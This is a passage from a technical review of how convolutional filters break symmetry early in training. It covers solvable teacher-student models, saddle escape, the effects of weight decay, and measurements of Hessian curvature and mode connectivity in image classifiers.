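together with the teacher's own $B_n\cdot B_m$, which never change. Physicists call such summary quantities order parameters. $Q$ measures how alike the student units are, and $R$ measures how much each of them resembles each teacher unit. If every step uses a fresh example and the input dimension $D$ is large, random fluctuations average out and $Q$ and $R$ follow ordinary differential equations.

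With two student units and a teacher with two orthogonal vectors of length 1, $R$ after specialisation is either the identity matrix or the identity with its columns swapped, depending on which student unit matches which teacher vector. Long before that, the student reaches a state in which all four entries of $R$ are equal. With the error function as activation and a small learning rate, a short calculation gives $1/\sqrt6 \approx 0.41$ for these entries and 1/3 for every entry of $Q$. The two student vectors then coincide and point midway between the two teacher vectors. The student's mean squared error at this point is about 3.5% of what it would be if the student always output zero, so nearly all of the error disappears before the units specialise.

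Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal, so the student units start out different. They become alike at an intermediate stage, because each moves towards the same average of the teacher's features, and they separate later. The random start also makes one student unit lean slightly towards one teacher unit, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt D$. This lean grows exponentially on the plateau, as $d$ does in the two-kernel example, so the time to escape is proportional to $\log D$.

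### One filter with room to move

A plateau can occur without interchangeable filters. Mori and Weber found one in a convolutional student with a single filter, where it arises because a pattern can sit in more than one place inside the kernel.

Their inputs have $P$ positions with $D$ features each, like a small grid deep in a network that has many channels. The teacher's kernel consists of $k_t$ weight vectors $w_0,\dots,w_{k_t-1}$, one for each position in its window. The network applies the kernel everywhere, with periodic borders, and adds up the results:

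$$f^\star(x) = \sum_{p} g\left(\frac{w_0\cdot x_p + w_1\cdot x_{p+1} + \dots + w_{k_t-1}\cdot x_{p+k_t-1}}{\sqrt{k_t D}}\right),$$

where $g$ is again the error function. The student has the same form, with weight vectors $\hat w_l$ and a kernel size $k_s$ at least as large as $k_t$. It trains by SGD on the squared error, with a new Gaussian input at each step. Two matrices describe its state. The entry $Q_{ij}$ is the scalar product of the student's own vectors $\hat w_i$ and $\hat w_j$, divided by $k_s D$. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the scalar product of the student's $\hat w_i$ and the teacher's $w_j$, divided by $D\sqrt{k_s k_t}$. The indices now run over positions within one kernel, where Saad and Solla's ran over hidden units. At random initialisation, $Q$ is close to the identity divided by $k_s$ and $R$ is close to zero, both with deviations of order $1/\sqrt D$. Mori and Weber derive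 closed equations for $Q$ and $R$ as functions of $\alpha = t/D$, the number of examples divided by $D$. Although the equations are exact only for infinite $D$, single simulated runs with $D = 1{,}000$ already match them.

If both kernels are smaller than the input, the student has $k_s-k_t+1$ perfect solutions. Each is a rescaled copy of the teacher's kernel at a different shift, with zeros elsewhere. With $k_t=1$ and $k_s=3$, the teacher's single vector can be on the left, in the middle or on the right of the student's kernel. This is a simple case of the shift symmetry from the previous section. The borders are periodic, and no later layer has to undo the shift because the output sums over all positions.

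A student whose kernel is the same size as the teacher's learns quickly, from a number of examples proportional to $D$. A student with a larger kernel at first resembles all the solutions about equally. It then reaches a plateau where it overlaps with each solution as much as with that solution's mirror image (the left and right solutions in the example). Its error stays well above zero for a long time, then drops abruptly as the student settles on one solution.

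The cause is a reflection symmetry. Reversing the order of the vectors in both the teacher's and the student's kernel is equivalent to reflecting the input, and the reflected inputs have the same distribution. Mori and Weber prove that their equations preserve this symmetry, so a student that starts with exactly $R=0$ and $Q=I/k_s$ never leaves the plateau. A random start violates the symmetry by about $1/\sqrt D$, and the violation grows as $e^{\kappa\alpha}$ for some positive $\kappa$. It reaches order one when

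$$\alpha \approx \frac{\ln D}{2\kappa},$$

which corresponds to a number of examples proportional to $D\log D$. When the two kernels have the same size, the reflection maps the only solution to itself, so the student can reach it without breaking anything.

In Mori and Weber's calculations, a student with $k_s=3$ and $k_t=1$ never settled on the middle solution when $D$ was large enough. That solution is its own mirror image, and settling on it would have avoided the delay.

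The reflection symmetry is proved, but the contrast between $D$ and $D\log D$ comes from solving the equations numerically, for teacher kernels of size 1 and 2 and values of $D$ up to $10^{12}$. The plateau persisted when the features at different positions had a correlation of 0.5. In practice the logarithm matters little, since $\ln D$ rises only from 4.2 to 6.2 between 64 and 512 channels. It matters more that convolution adds a symmetry of its own, which training may have to break even for a single filter.

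Mori and Weber also trained a student without weight sharing, which has a separate kernel at each position. If the positions are independent and the two students start from matching weights, both follow the same trajectory, but the convolutional one is exactly $P$ times faster because its single kernel receives a gradient from every position. With six positions, a plateau would last six times as long without sharing. If the positions are correlated, this relation is no longer exact, and the student without sharing can converge faster at the same learning rate.

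### Waiting near zero

Small weights can also cause a plateau, whether or not the filters are alike. The output of a deep network contains a product of weights from every layer, so if several layers start close to zero, each of them receives a tiny gradient.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first escape takes when $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at a scale of about one. Up to constant factors,

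$$\text{escape time} \sim \frac{1}{\Gamma}\times\begin{cases} 1, & r=1,\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon), & r=2,\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)}, & r\ge 3, \end{cases}$$

where $\Gamma = \|\mathbb{E}[yx]\|$ is the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the target. The total depth affects only the constants.

A chain of $r$ equal weights $a$ with output $a^r x$ shows where the three cases come from. While the output is small, the gradient on each weight is $\Gamma$ times the product of the others, so $\dot a = \Gamma a^{r-1}$. A single weight grows at a constant rate. Two weights grow exponentially, so the time to reach size one is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With three, $1/a$ decreases at a constant rate, so the time is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\Gamma = 1$, the weights take about 4.6 units of time to reach size one if $r=2$, about 100 if $r=3$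 and about 5,000 if $r=4$.

These saddles differ from the one in the two-kernel example. With three or more small layers, the Hessian at the origin may have no negative eigenvalues, and only higher derivatives reveal a direction in which the loss decreases. Someone who checked only for negative curvature at the start of such a run might mistake the saddle for a minimum.

The first escape does not yet give the hidden units different roles. Rawal and DeWeese show that when the teacher has several features and the output is a single number, the student leaves the saddle only once. Its overlaps with all the features grow together, in proportions that the teacher and the inputs fix in advance. This agrees with the committee machine, in which the units first learn a common average and then divide it up. The theory assumes fully connected layers, gradient flow, $\Gamma > 0$ and a smooth activation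 such as tanh, so it does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) fills part of that gap. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot prove that the best direction of escape from the origin has a low-rank bias in the deeper layers. In that direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$'s weight matrix is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other. The units in such a layer tend to share one dominant pattern, but the guarantee is weak, since the guaranteed factor is only 2 in layer 16.

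### Kernels recruited one after another

After the first escape, training from small weights often proceeds in stages. Zhang and colleagues explain the stages by showing how the critical points of narrow networks reappear in wide ones.

Suppose a network with one kernel has reached its lowest possible loss. If we add a second kernel with the same incoming weights and split the original outgoing weights between the two, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. Adding a kernel whose weights are all zero has the same effect, as does adding a rescaled copy if the activation is ReLU. The best one-kernel solution is therefore a critical point of every wider network. Under mild conditions it is a saddle, because a second kernel that did something new would lower the loss. Likewise, the best two-kernel solution is a critical point of a three-kernel network, and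 so on.

Paths connect these saddles. Tied units stay tied, so gradient flow cannot leave the set of weights with, say, two distinct kernels. A suitable small push away from the one-kernel saddle puts the network in this set, and the flow then carries it to a critical point with two effective kernels. Each such transition appears in the loss curve as a plateau followed by a drop. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations, a linear and a ReLU convolutional network both paused at a one-kernel solution before reaching a two-kernel one. The ReLU network's kernels had two weights each, so they can be plotted as points in a plane. The points lay along a single ray from the origin during the pause and along two rays at the end.

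"Recruiting a kernel" can mean different things in different networks. In a linear network, all kernels grow at once, but along the direction that correlates best with the target, so the data determine the order in which components are learned. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets, the components along the corresponding directions grow as $e^{s_1t}$ and $e^{s_2t}$. By the time the first component has grown from $\varepsilon$ to order one, the second has reached only about $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $s_2$ half of $s_1$, that is 0.03. All the kernels are then nearly proportional to one another and count as one. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, a unit grows faster as it gets larger, so one that starts slightly ahead grows while the others remain close to zero, and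 the initial draw determines the order in which units grow.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the critical points and the sets connecting them exist in general. Whether training follows the connecting paths is less certain, because their arguments for it are heuristic and cover two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units. They also observe that the saddles visited in training involved kernels that were zero, proportional or linearly dependent, rather than exact duplicates with arbitrarily split outgoing weights.

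For deeper networks, Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study saddles at which some hidden neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that gradient flow lingers near such a saddle while the weights of these neurons stay small but converge in direction. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved to another saddle of the same type, with more neurons active. They could not prove that this move occurs, and they describe saddle-to-saddle learning throughout a deep network's training as an open problem.

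### Too many channels for a visible feature

The models so far concern how long filters take to specialize. Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, raise the possibility that in a wide enough layer the filters show no trace of the teacher's feature, even after unlimited training.

Naveh and Ringel's student is a two-layer linear convolutional network with $C$ channels. Each kernel has $S$ weights, and its windows do not overlap. The teacher has a single kernel $w^*$. They train the student with weight decay and noisy gradients until its weights fluctuate around an equilibrium. A network and its copy with all signs reversed are equally likely, so the kernels average to zero over many runs. Naveh and Ringel therefore examine the covariance matrix of the $C$ kernels, whose eigenvalues would form a predictable band if the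 kernels were pure noise.

Below a critical number of channels, one eigenvalue lies outside the band and its eigenvector points partly along $w^*$, but above that number the eigenvalues are indistinguishable from those of noise. In one example, the theory predicted a critical number of 473, very close to where the measured curves crossed. The change becomes sharp only in the limit of large kernels and many examples.

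The critical number comes from a competition between two effects. All the channels together carry the teacher's feature, so its contribution to the covariance falls as $1/C$. The smallest contribution that can stand out from noise is $\sqrt{S/C}$, which falls more slowly. Setting the two equal gives, to leading order,

$$C_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{4}{S\,\big(S^{-1} + S\sigma^2/n\big)^4}$$

for inputs with $S$ windows, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. More data raises the threshold. Above it, the feature is still there as a statistical tendency across many trained networks, but one cannot read it off the kernels of a single network.

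This transition suggests that a wide layer can fit the data through many small shared adjustments, without any filter becoming a recognisable detector. However, it is a property of the equilibrium and doesn't show the order of events during training. Since the teacher has only one feature, it also can't show whether filters take on different roles.

### Weight decay pulls filters back together

Weight decay works against specialisation, because averaging two filters lowers the sum of squares. The two-kernel example shows how this competition plays out. Add the penalty $\gamma(u^2+v^2)$ to the loss. At the origin, the eigenvalue along $(1,-1)$ rises from −2 to $-2+2\gamma$. As long as $\gamma$ is below 1, the origin is still a saddle, and the minima are at

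$$(u,v) = \pm\big(\sqrt{1-\gamma},\,-\sqrt{1-\gamma}\big).$$

For $\gamma=0.19$, the weights are ±0.9 and the composed kernel is $[1,0,-0.81]$, a slightly weakened edge detector. As $\gamma$ increases to 1, the two minima move towards each other and merge at the origin. For $\gamma\ge 1$, the only minimum has two equal kernels, which together copy their input.

Ziyin shows that the same competition determines whether any two nearly equal filters merge or separate. For such a pair, the Hessian splits into one block for changes that keep the filters equal and another for changes that separate them, so to a first approximation the difference between the filters evolves on its own. Weight decay raises every eigenvalue in the second block by the same amount. If this makes them all positive, the difference shrinks and the filters merge; otherwise, the difference grows.

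The exact threshold is known for linear networks with one output. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, show that with one hidden layer, all the weights collapse to zero once the weight decay exceeds $\|\mathbb{E}[xy]\|$. This is the same quantity as Rawal and DeWeese's $\Gamma$, because small weights grow at a rate proportional to $\Gamma$, weight decay subtracts from that rate, and the threshold is where the two cancel. Just below the threshold, the size of the weights is proportional to the square root of the distance from it, as in the two-kernel example.

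With two or more hidden layers, the change is abrupt. The data-dependent part of the loss then varies with a product of at least three weights, while the weight decay term involves a product of only two, so weight decay always dominates close to zero. This makes the origin a local minimum for any positive weight decay, and a run that starts too close to it can get stuck even when a much better solution exists. In Ziyin and Ueda's experiments, the transition came at a weight decay of about 0.45 with one hidden layer and about 0.15 with two. These thresholds are for the collapse of the whole network. A pair of filters can merge at a much weaker weight decay if making them different barely improves the fit to the data.

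Noise from small batches can have the same effect. The loss on each batch has the same swap symmetry as the full loss, so the noise can only multiply the difference between two filters. Suppose half of the batches multiply the difference by 1.5 and the other half by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so training on the full loss would separate the filters. But one step of each kind gives 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many steps the typical difference shrinks to nothing. Ziyin shows that this happens in general when the average logarithm of the factor is negative, which requires a large learning rate or very noisy gradients.

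In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) present a version of the proposal that changes in symmetry dominate training. They conjecture that a given amount of regularisation sets a minimum distance between filters that stay distinct, which would limit the number of different filters a layer could hold, however wide it was. They prove a special case of this conjecture, but concede that symmetry alone explains few of their examples, most of which also need weight decay or noise. In a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Ziyin found blocks of units with strongly correlated responses in the penultimate layer, and such blocks were rare without weight decay. One would expect these correlations from the theory, but they are weaker evidence for it than equal weights would be.

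### How real networks depart from the models

The equal-gradient proof applies unchanged to image classifiers, but the calculations of how filters specialise, and how fast, depend on assumptions that do not hold for most real networks.

Initialisation is the most important of these. In PyTorch's example layer, each filter has 144 weights drawn at random, and the cosine of the angle between two such filters is typically about 1/12, so they start nearly orthogonal. Whether they ever come as close together as the committee machine's units has to be tested empirically. The weights are not vanishingly small either, but with the default range of −1/12 to 1/12, one convolution followed by ReLU multiplies the typical size of the signal by about 0.4. Ten such layers would reduce it roughly ten-thousandfold, so a deep plain network may still start close to the small-weight regime. Zhang and colleagues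 note that changing only the initialisation can replace the stages with smooth progress.

Batch normalisation makes a filter's output independent of the scale of its weights, so training need not stall for long while the weights are near zero. For the same reason, weight decay does not weaken the filter's response, and Ziyin and Ueda's threshold has no direct counterpart. In a residual network, the shortcut carries the signal past a block even if the block's weights are close to zero.

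Mori and Weber point out that their Gaussian inputs have no localised structure, that the task is regression and that each example appears only once. Photographs, by contrast, contain objects in particular places, and classifiers are typically trained on the same images many times. Zero padding breaks the shift symmetry near the borders, so the loss can differ between shifts of the same kernel. A photograph and its mirror image may not be equally likely, for instance if they contain text, and then the reflection symmetry behind Mori and Weber's plateau is only approximate.

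The solvable students have about as many units as their teachers have features, or have a teacher with only one feature. A real layer may have far more filters than it needs, so several can share a role, or some can stay unused, without raising the loss much. The models therefore do not predict how many filters will end up different in a given network. But they suggest where to look for plateaus, and Rawal and DeWeese cite experiments in which supervised convolutional networks showed stepwise loss curves as the experimenters varied the scale of the initial weights or the strength of feature learning.

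## What has been measured in convolutional networks early in training

In the solvable models, a network starts near a symmetric saddle and leaves it along directions in which the loss curves downward. If image classifiers do the same, negative curvature should be strong at the start of training and fade as the filters take on different roles. Researchers have measured the curvature, the filters and how early in training the region of the loss surface where a run will end up becomes fixed, but mostly in separate experiments on different networks.

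### The straight line from start to finish

The claim that symmetry breaking makes early training non-convex goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who plotted the loss along straight lines through parameter space. They based the claim partly on how closely their plots for real networks resembled the plot for a toy model, $y = w_1w_2x$. In the toy model, the loss on the line from the saddle to the minimum is nearly flat at first and curves downward for the first 58% of the way.

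The convolutional network, with its low barrier near the start, fits this explanation less well than the other networks do. A network can leave a symmetric saddle without crossing a barrier, because the loss falls from the start along the escape direction. Goodfellow and colleagues' other explanation for the barrier, that the initial weights were too large, seems at least as plausible.

They also measured how far training strayed from the line. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the part of the weight vector along the line always made up at least two thirds of its length. Off the line, they sometimes found obstacles, such as a ravine that bent the path, but no sign that saddles or local minima slowed training. This makes the work poor evidence that training stalls for a long time at a saddle.

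A line is also a poor detector of negative curvature. If $q_i$ are the unit eigenvectors of the Hessian $H$ and $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues, the curvature along a unit direction $v$ is

$$v^\top H v = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v\cdot q_i)^2,$$

which is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. Suppose 1% of the weight falls on an eigenvalue of 20 and the other 99% on eigenvalues of −0.1. The average is then about +0.1, and the line looks convex even though the loss curves downward in nearly every direction that contributes to it. The failure of the smooth descent to reappear in larger, more modern networks weakens the original reading further. To learn how non-convex the surface is at a given point, one needs the eigenvalues themselves.

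### Finding eigenvalues without writing down the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with 3.3 million weights would take up about 20 terabytes, according to Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*. Fortunately, one can multiply it by a vector without storing it. For a small number $\epsilon$,

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon},$$

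and automatic differentiation gives the exact product at a similar cost. Repeated multiplication stretches a random vector most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. The Lanczos algorithm, a refinement of this idea, finds several eigenvalues at both ends of the spectrum.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimated the whole distribution of Hessian eigenvalues. They ran 90 Lanczos steps from each of several random vectors and averaged the results. On a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimated and exact curves were almost identical. The method replaces each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so it can't distinguish eigenvalues much smaller than that from zero. Negative eigenvalues that seem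 to "disappear" may therefore only have become too small to detect.

### Negative curvature is largest at the start

Ghorbani and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-32 with 460,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. At initialisation, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum, which means the loss was strongly non-convex there. After 400 steps, less than 1% of the run, these eigenvalues had disappeared and the spectrum had settled into a stable shape, with more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues close to zero. The same thing happened on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and in VGG networks, which have no shortcut connections.

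Weaker negative curvature lasted much longer. At the end of training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues had a total size of 0.434, against 0.449 for the positive ones. Squaring the eigenvalues, which gives more weight to the large ones, changes the totals to 0.025 and 0.036. On CIFAR-10, the totals of the squares were 0.025 and 0.179, so positive curvature was far more dominant. Ghorbani and colleagues connect this difference to the remaining loss, since a network can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but not ImageNet.

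Alain and colleagues' network with 3.3 million weights was a LeNet with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on MNIST. They also tracked the extreme eigenvalues on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the largest positive eigenvalues eventually levelled off, but the most negative eigenvalue changed differently on each. A fast drop in negative curvature is therefore not universal, at least for the single most negative eigenvalue.

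The directions of negative curvature were short-lived. Alain and colleagues took the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue at step 2,500 and computed the curvature along it at other steps, where it was often positive. The direction with the largest positive curvature was much more stable. We would expect such sign changes near a symmetric saddle. In the two-kernel edge detector, for example, the curvature along the direction that separates the kernels rises from −2 at the saddle to +4 at the minimum. But the curvature along a direction can change sign for many other reasons.

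Their measurements of the loss along these directions are harder to reconcile with an escape from a saddle. They moved the weights along each eigenvector as far as was useful and recorded how much the loss fell. The largest falls were along directions of negative curvature, and the possible falls there stayed about the same size throughout training. The optimiser evidently left most of this possible reduction unused, whereas a network that had escaped a saddle along its directions of most negative curvature should have used up much of it.

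*On the Convex Behavior of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports curvature along the gradient, which is closer to the direction the network moves in. This curvature was seldom negative during SGD. In wide networks it was positive at the start and end of training and near zero in between. In the two-kernel example, by contrast, the gradient during the escape points along the direction of negative curvature. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because a batch gradient can lie mostly in a few steep directions while the network makes slow progress in others. Ghorbani and colleagues saw this concentration of the gradient in networks without batch normalisation. Still, SGD seems to follow a mostly convex path through a strongly non-convex surface.

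Yunis's (2026) doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, which includes experiments from 2022, similarly reports a curvature ratio that was negative almost throughout training but so small that the local non-convexity appeared unimportant. The loss along the line between a pair of updates was convex with probability close to 1 throughout the run.

*There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) reports that the positive eigenvalues were always larger in magnitude than the negative ones in networks that included VGG-16 and AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. This may not contradict the ResNet-32 result, because these networks trained on the full dataset at every step and the measurements were $1/\eta$ steps apart, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.001$, measurements 1,000 steps apart could have missed a brief phase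 of large negative eigenvalues.

### Positive curvature grows until the steps become unstable

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest eigenvalue peaked early, when training accuracy was near 60%. The peak was 26.27 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 211.17 at a learning rate of 0.01.

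A short calculation accounts for these numbers rather well. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, the network overshoots by more than it corrects, and the oscillation grows. The limit is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{\eta},$$

or 20 for the larger learning rate and 200 for the smaller. Jastrzębski and colleagues propose that curvature rises until it reaches a limit of this kind, which they call the break-even point, and that SGD then stays out of more sharply curved regions. Noise from small batches lowers the limit, and smaller batches did give lower peaks. The measured peaks are slightly above $2/\eta$, so the formula is a guide and not an exact law. The estimates also came from a small part of the training set.

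Batch normalisation changes how curvature evolves early in training. Jastrzębski and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance, which rises and falls roughly with the Hessian's during this period. With batch normalisation, their network's eigenvalue started high and then fell, except at the lowest learning rate. Curvature therefore grows at first only in some architectures and settings.

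A large positive eigenvalue means only that the loss curves steeply upward in some direction, so this growth is not evidence that the loss becomes more non-convex, although people sometimes cite it as such. The upward curvature can easily grow while the large downward curvature disappears.

*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) tracked a small network with 7,030 weights, trained on shrunken MNIST digits. Within a few steps, 0.5% of the eigenvalues, about 35 of them, held most of the Hessian's energy. The space spanned by their eigenvectors changed little from initialisation onwards. Symmetry breaking should show up as a change, so these top directions are a poor place to look for it.

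### When the filters acquire structure

In *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026) studied the filters rather than the curvature, by tracking the shape of the cloud that many learned filters form.

They took every 3 by 3 slice of every filter, subtracted its mean and scaled it to length 1, so that each slice became a point on a sphere in nine-dimensional space. Earlier work had found that after training such points gather around circles. Edge detectors show how a circle can arise. A slice whose weights increase steadily in the direction at angle $\varphi$ has, before scaling, the entries

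$$w(u,v) = u\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi, \qquad u,v\in\{-1,0,1\},$$

and as $\varphi$ goes through a full turn, the point traces a closed loop.

To find loops in a cloud of points, one joins all points closer together than some distance $r$ and gradually increases $r$. A loop appears at one value of $r$ and fills in at a larger one, and the difference is its lifetime. Random clouds have many loops with short lifetimes, while points around a circle have one with a long lifetime. If $p_i$ is loop $i$'s share of the total lifetime, the persistent entropy is

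$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

It is 0 for a single loop and about 3.5 for 32 equal loops, so a sharp drop means that a few loops have come to dominate.

Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with two convolutional layers on MNIST and pooled the 64 first-layer filters from each into one cloud of points. Every 100 steps, they analysed the densest 30% of the points. The cloud was disordered up to step 100, showed a distinct loop around step 300, and met their criterion for being organised from about step 500, which is roughly one pass through the training images at a batch size of 128. A second loop appeared from step 6,000, when test accuracy had already reached 99%.

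With 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer met the criterion only from about step 11,100, after more than 27 passes through the data, when test accuracy had nearly levelled off. This was much later than on MNIST, but the dataset may not explain all of the difference, because the optimisers also differed and the architectures varied slightly. The MNIST networks were trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and the CIFAR-10 networks with SGD, momentum and weight decay.

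The second layers behaved differently from the first. On MNIST, a few loops dominated at first, and many comparable ones replaced them after about step 3,000. On CIFAR-10, a few loops dominated between about steps 1,200 and 5,700 and then became less prominent. If the first layer's drop in entropy is a sign of specialisation, either the second layer specialises in some other way or its specialisation needs a different measure.

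The researchers chose the criteria for onset after looking at the data, and different criteria would presumably give different onset times. They discarded loops with lifetimes below 0.15 for the MNIST first layer and 0.13 for CIFAR-10, and they set the maximum number of dominant loops by inspection. On MNIST, "organised" means in practice that no more than two loops survive the cut-off.

A more basic problem is that the points are pooled across networks. A loop in them shows which patterns filters tend to learn over many runs, but not whether the filters within one network learned different patterns. If each of the 100 MNIST networks learned 64 copies of a single edge detector, with an orientation that varied at random from network to network, the pooled points could still form a circle.

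The first-layer filters start out scattered and gather around a circle, so their differences are random at first and then become organised. This differs from the solvable models in which filters start nearly identical and then specialise. The committee machine, whose units first become alike and then separate, is somewhat closer to the observations, but the pooled cloud shows no sign of an intermediate stage in which all filters coincide.

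### Copying a network in mid-training

A different experiment asks when the run's destination becomes fixed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps and then made two exact copies. They trained both copies to the end, but showed them the images in different orders and with different random distortions. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the final weights and $E(W)$ the fraction of images that the network with weights $W$ gets wrong. The barrier on the line between the two is

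$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) \;-\; \tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big).$$

Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier in error instead of loss, but the idea is the same. They evaluated 30 points on each line, averaged over nine combinations of initialisation and data order, and treated a barrier below two percentage points as no barrier.

When the copies separated at $k=0$, all the networks except a small LeNet had a barrier that reached the error rate of random guessing. With later branch points, the barrier shrank and eventually vanished. After that point in training, the order of the images no longer affected which linearly connected region the run ended in.

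| Network | Dataset | Branch point $k$ at which the barrier vanishes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable somewhat later, and Inception-v3, another large image classifier, was not stable at any branch point tested. The LeNet has about 266,000 weights, which matches a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, so its results are probably not evidence about convolution.

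Late copies stay connected even when they have as much time to drift apart as early ones. Frankle and colleagues gave every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length run with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. In another control, described by Yunis, the branches separated at the same time and saw the same data in the same order but did not start from a common partly trained network. They were not linearly connected. The branches must therefore share their early weights, because sharing the data order later on is not enough.

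In the noiseless two-kernel example, the initial difference between the kernels alone determines which kernel gets which role. At $k=0$, both copies of the ResNet-20 start with the same filters in the same order, including any slight lean of one filter towards one feature, but they don't end up together. Noise in the first couple of thousand steps must therefore be able to send the same initial weights to different regions. It may do this by reassigning roles among the filters, or by leading the copies to learn different features. The height of the barrier doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

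Pruning can also shift the branch point within a single architecture. After pruning to 16.8% of its weights, ResNet-20 became stable at step 500 instead of 2,000, and a pruned ResNet-50 did so at epoch 5 instead of 18. However, the pruning method used a fully trained network to choose which weights to remove, so the pruned networks carried some information about the final solution. Randomly pruned ResNets of the same size never became stable.

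*Model Merging* (2026) still presents Frankle and colleagues' conclusion as the standard account of when vision networks become robust to SGD noise. Yunis extends it from lines to the whole region enclosed by many branches, and finds that the earliest split that produces a convex region of low loss often comes before the loss has halved. Networks in such a region still get different training examples right, so the region does not determine which function a network learns.

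### Whether the filters cause the negative curvature

Early negative curvature has an explanation that doesn't mention filters at all. For a network with outputs $f_c$, the chain rule splits the Hessian of the loss into two parts,

$$H = G + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_c \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_c}\,\nabla^2 f_c(x_i).$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so all negative curvature comes from the second part of the Hessian. Each term in that part contains the factor $\partial\ell_i/\partial f_c$, which measures how far the output is from its target. These factors are large for nearly every image at the start of training and become small in a network that fits its data well. Negative curvature should therefore shrink in almost any network that learns, whether or not it has interchangeable filters.

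Several measurements are consistent with this. In *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019), the sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss, as the paper's theory predicts. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found that the negative eigenvalues left at the end of training were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. The contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is also consistent, since the network that couldn't fit its data kept relatively more negative curvature.

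The two explanations can both be true. In the two-kernel example, the errors are $u+v$ and $uv+1$. At the saddle, $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the error term adds 2 along the direction that keeps the kernels equal and subtracts 2 along the direction that separates them. The saddle's negative curvature therefore comes from the remaining error and happens to lie along the direction of specialisation. In a large network, the error term could produce negative curvature in many other directions.

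*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports the eigenvalues at a real saddle. During a plateau, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. After convergence, the smallest was about +0.0001. The negative curvature along the escape direction was some 560 times weaker than the curvature along the steepest direction. Since the negative curvature that matters for a plateau can be this small, the disappearance of *large* negative eigenvalues is a doubtful marker of an escape. The relevant eigenvalue is also close to the limit of what Ghorbani and colleagues' method can resolve.

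The timing of these changes doesn't link them either. On CIFAR-10, the large negative eigenvalues vanished within 400 steps in a ResNet-32, the final region was settled after 2,000 steps in a ResNet-20, and the first-layer filters met the criterion for circular structure after 11,100 steps in a network with two convolutional layers. The networks and training settings differ, so the order might change if someone measured all three in one run, but these measurements give no reason to think that the three changes are the same event.

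There is direct evidence that convolutional networks have strong negative curvature at the start of training and that it declines rapidly in some networks, that organised patterns emerge in pooled first-layer filters, and that the region of the loss surface where training ends is fixed early. The claims that filters break their symmetry by leaving a saddle, and that this makes early training non-convex, are inferences from solvable models.

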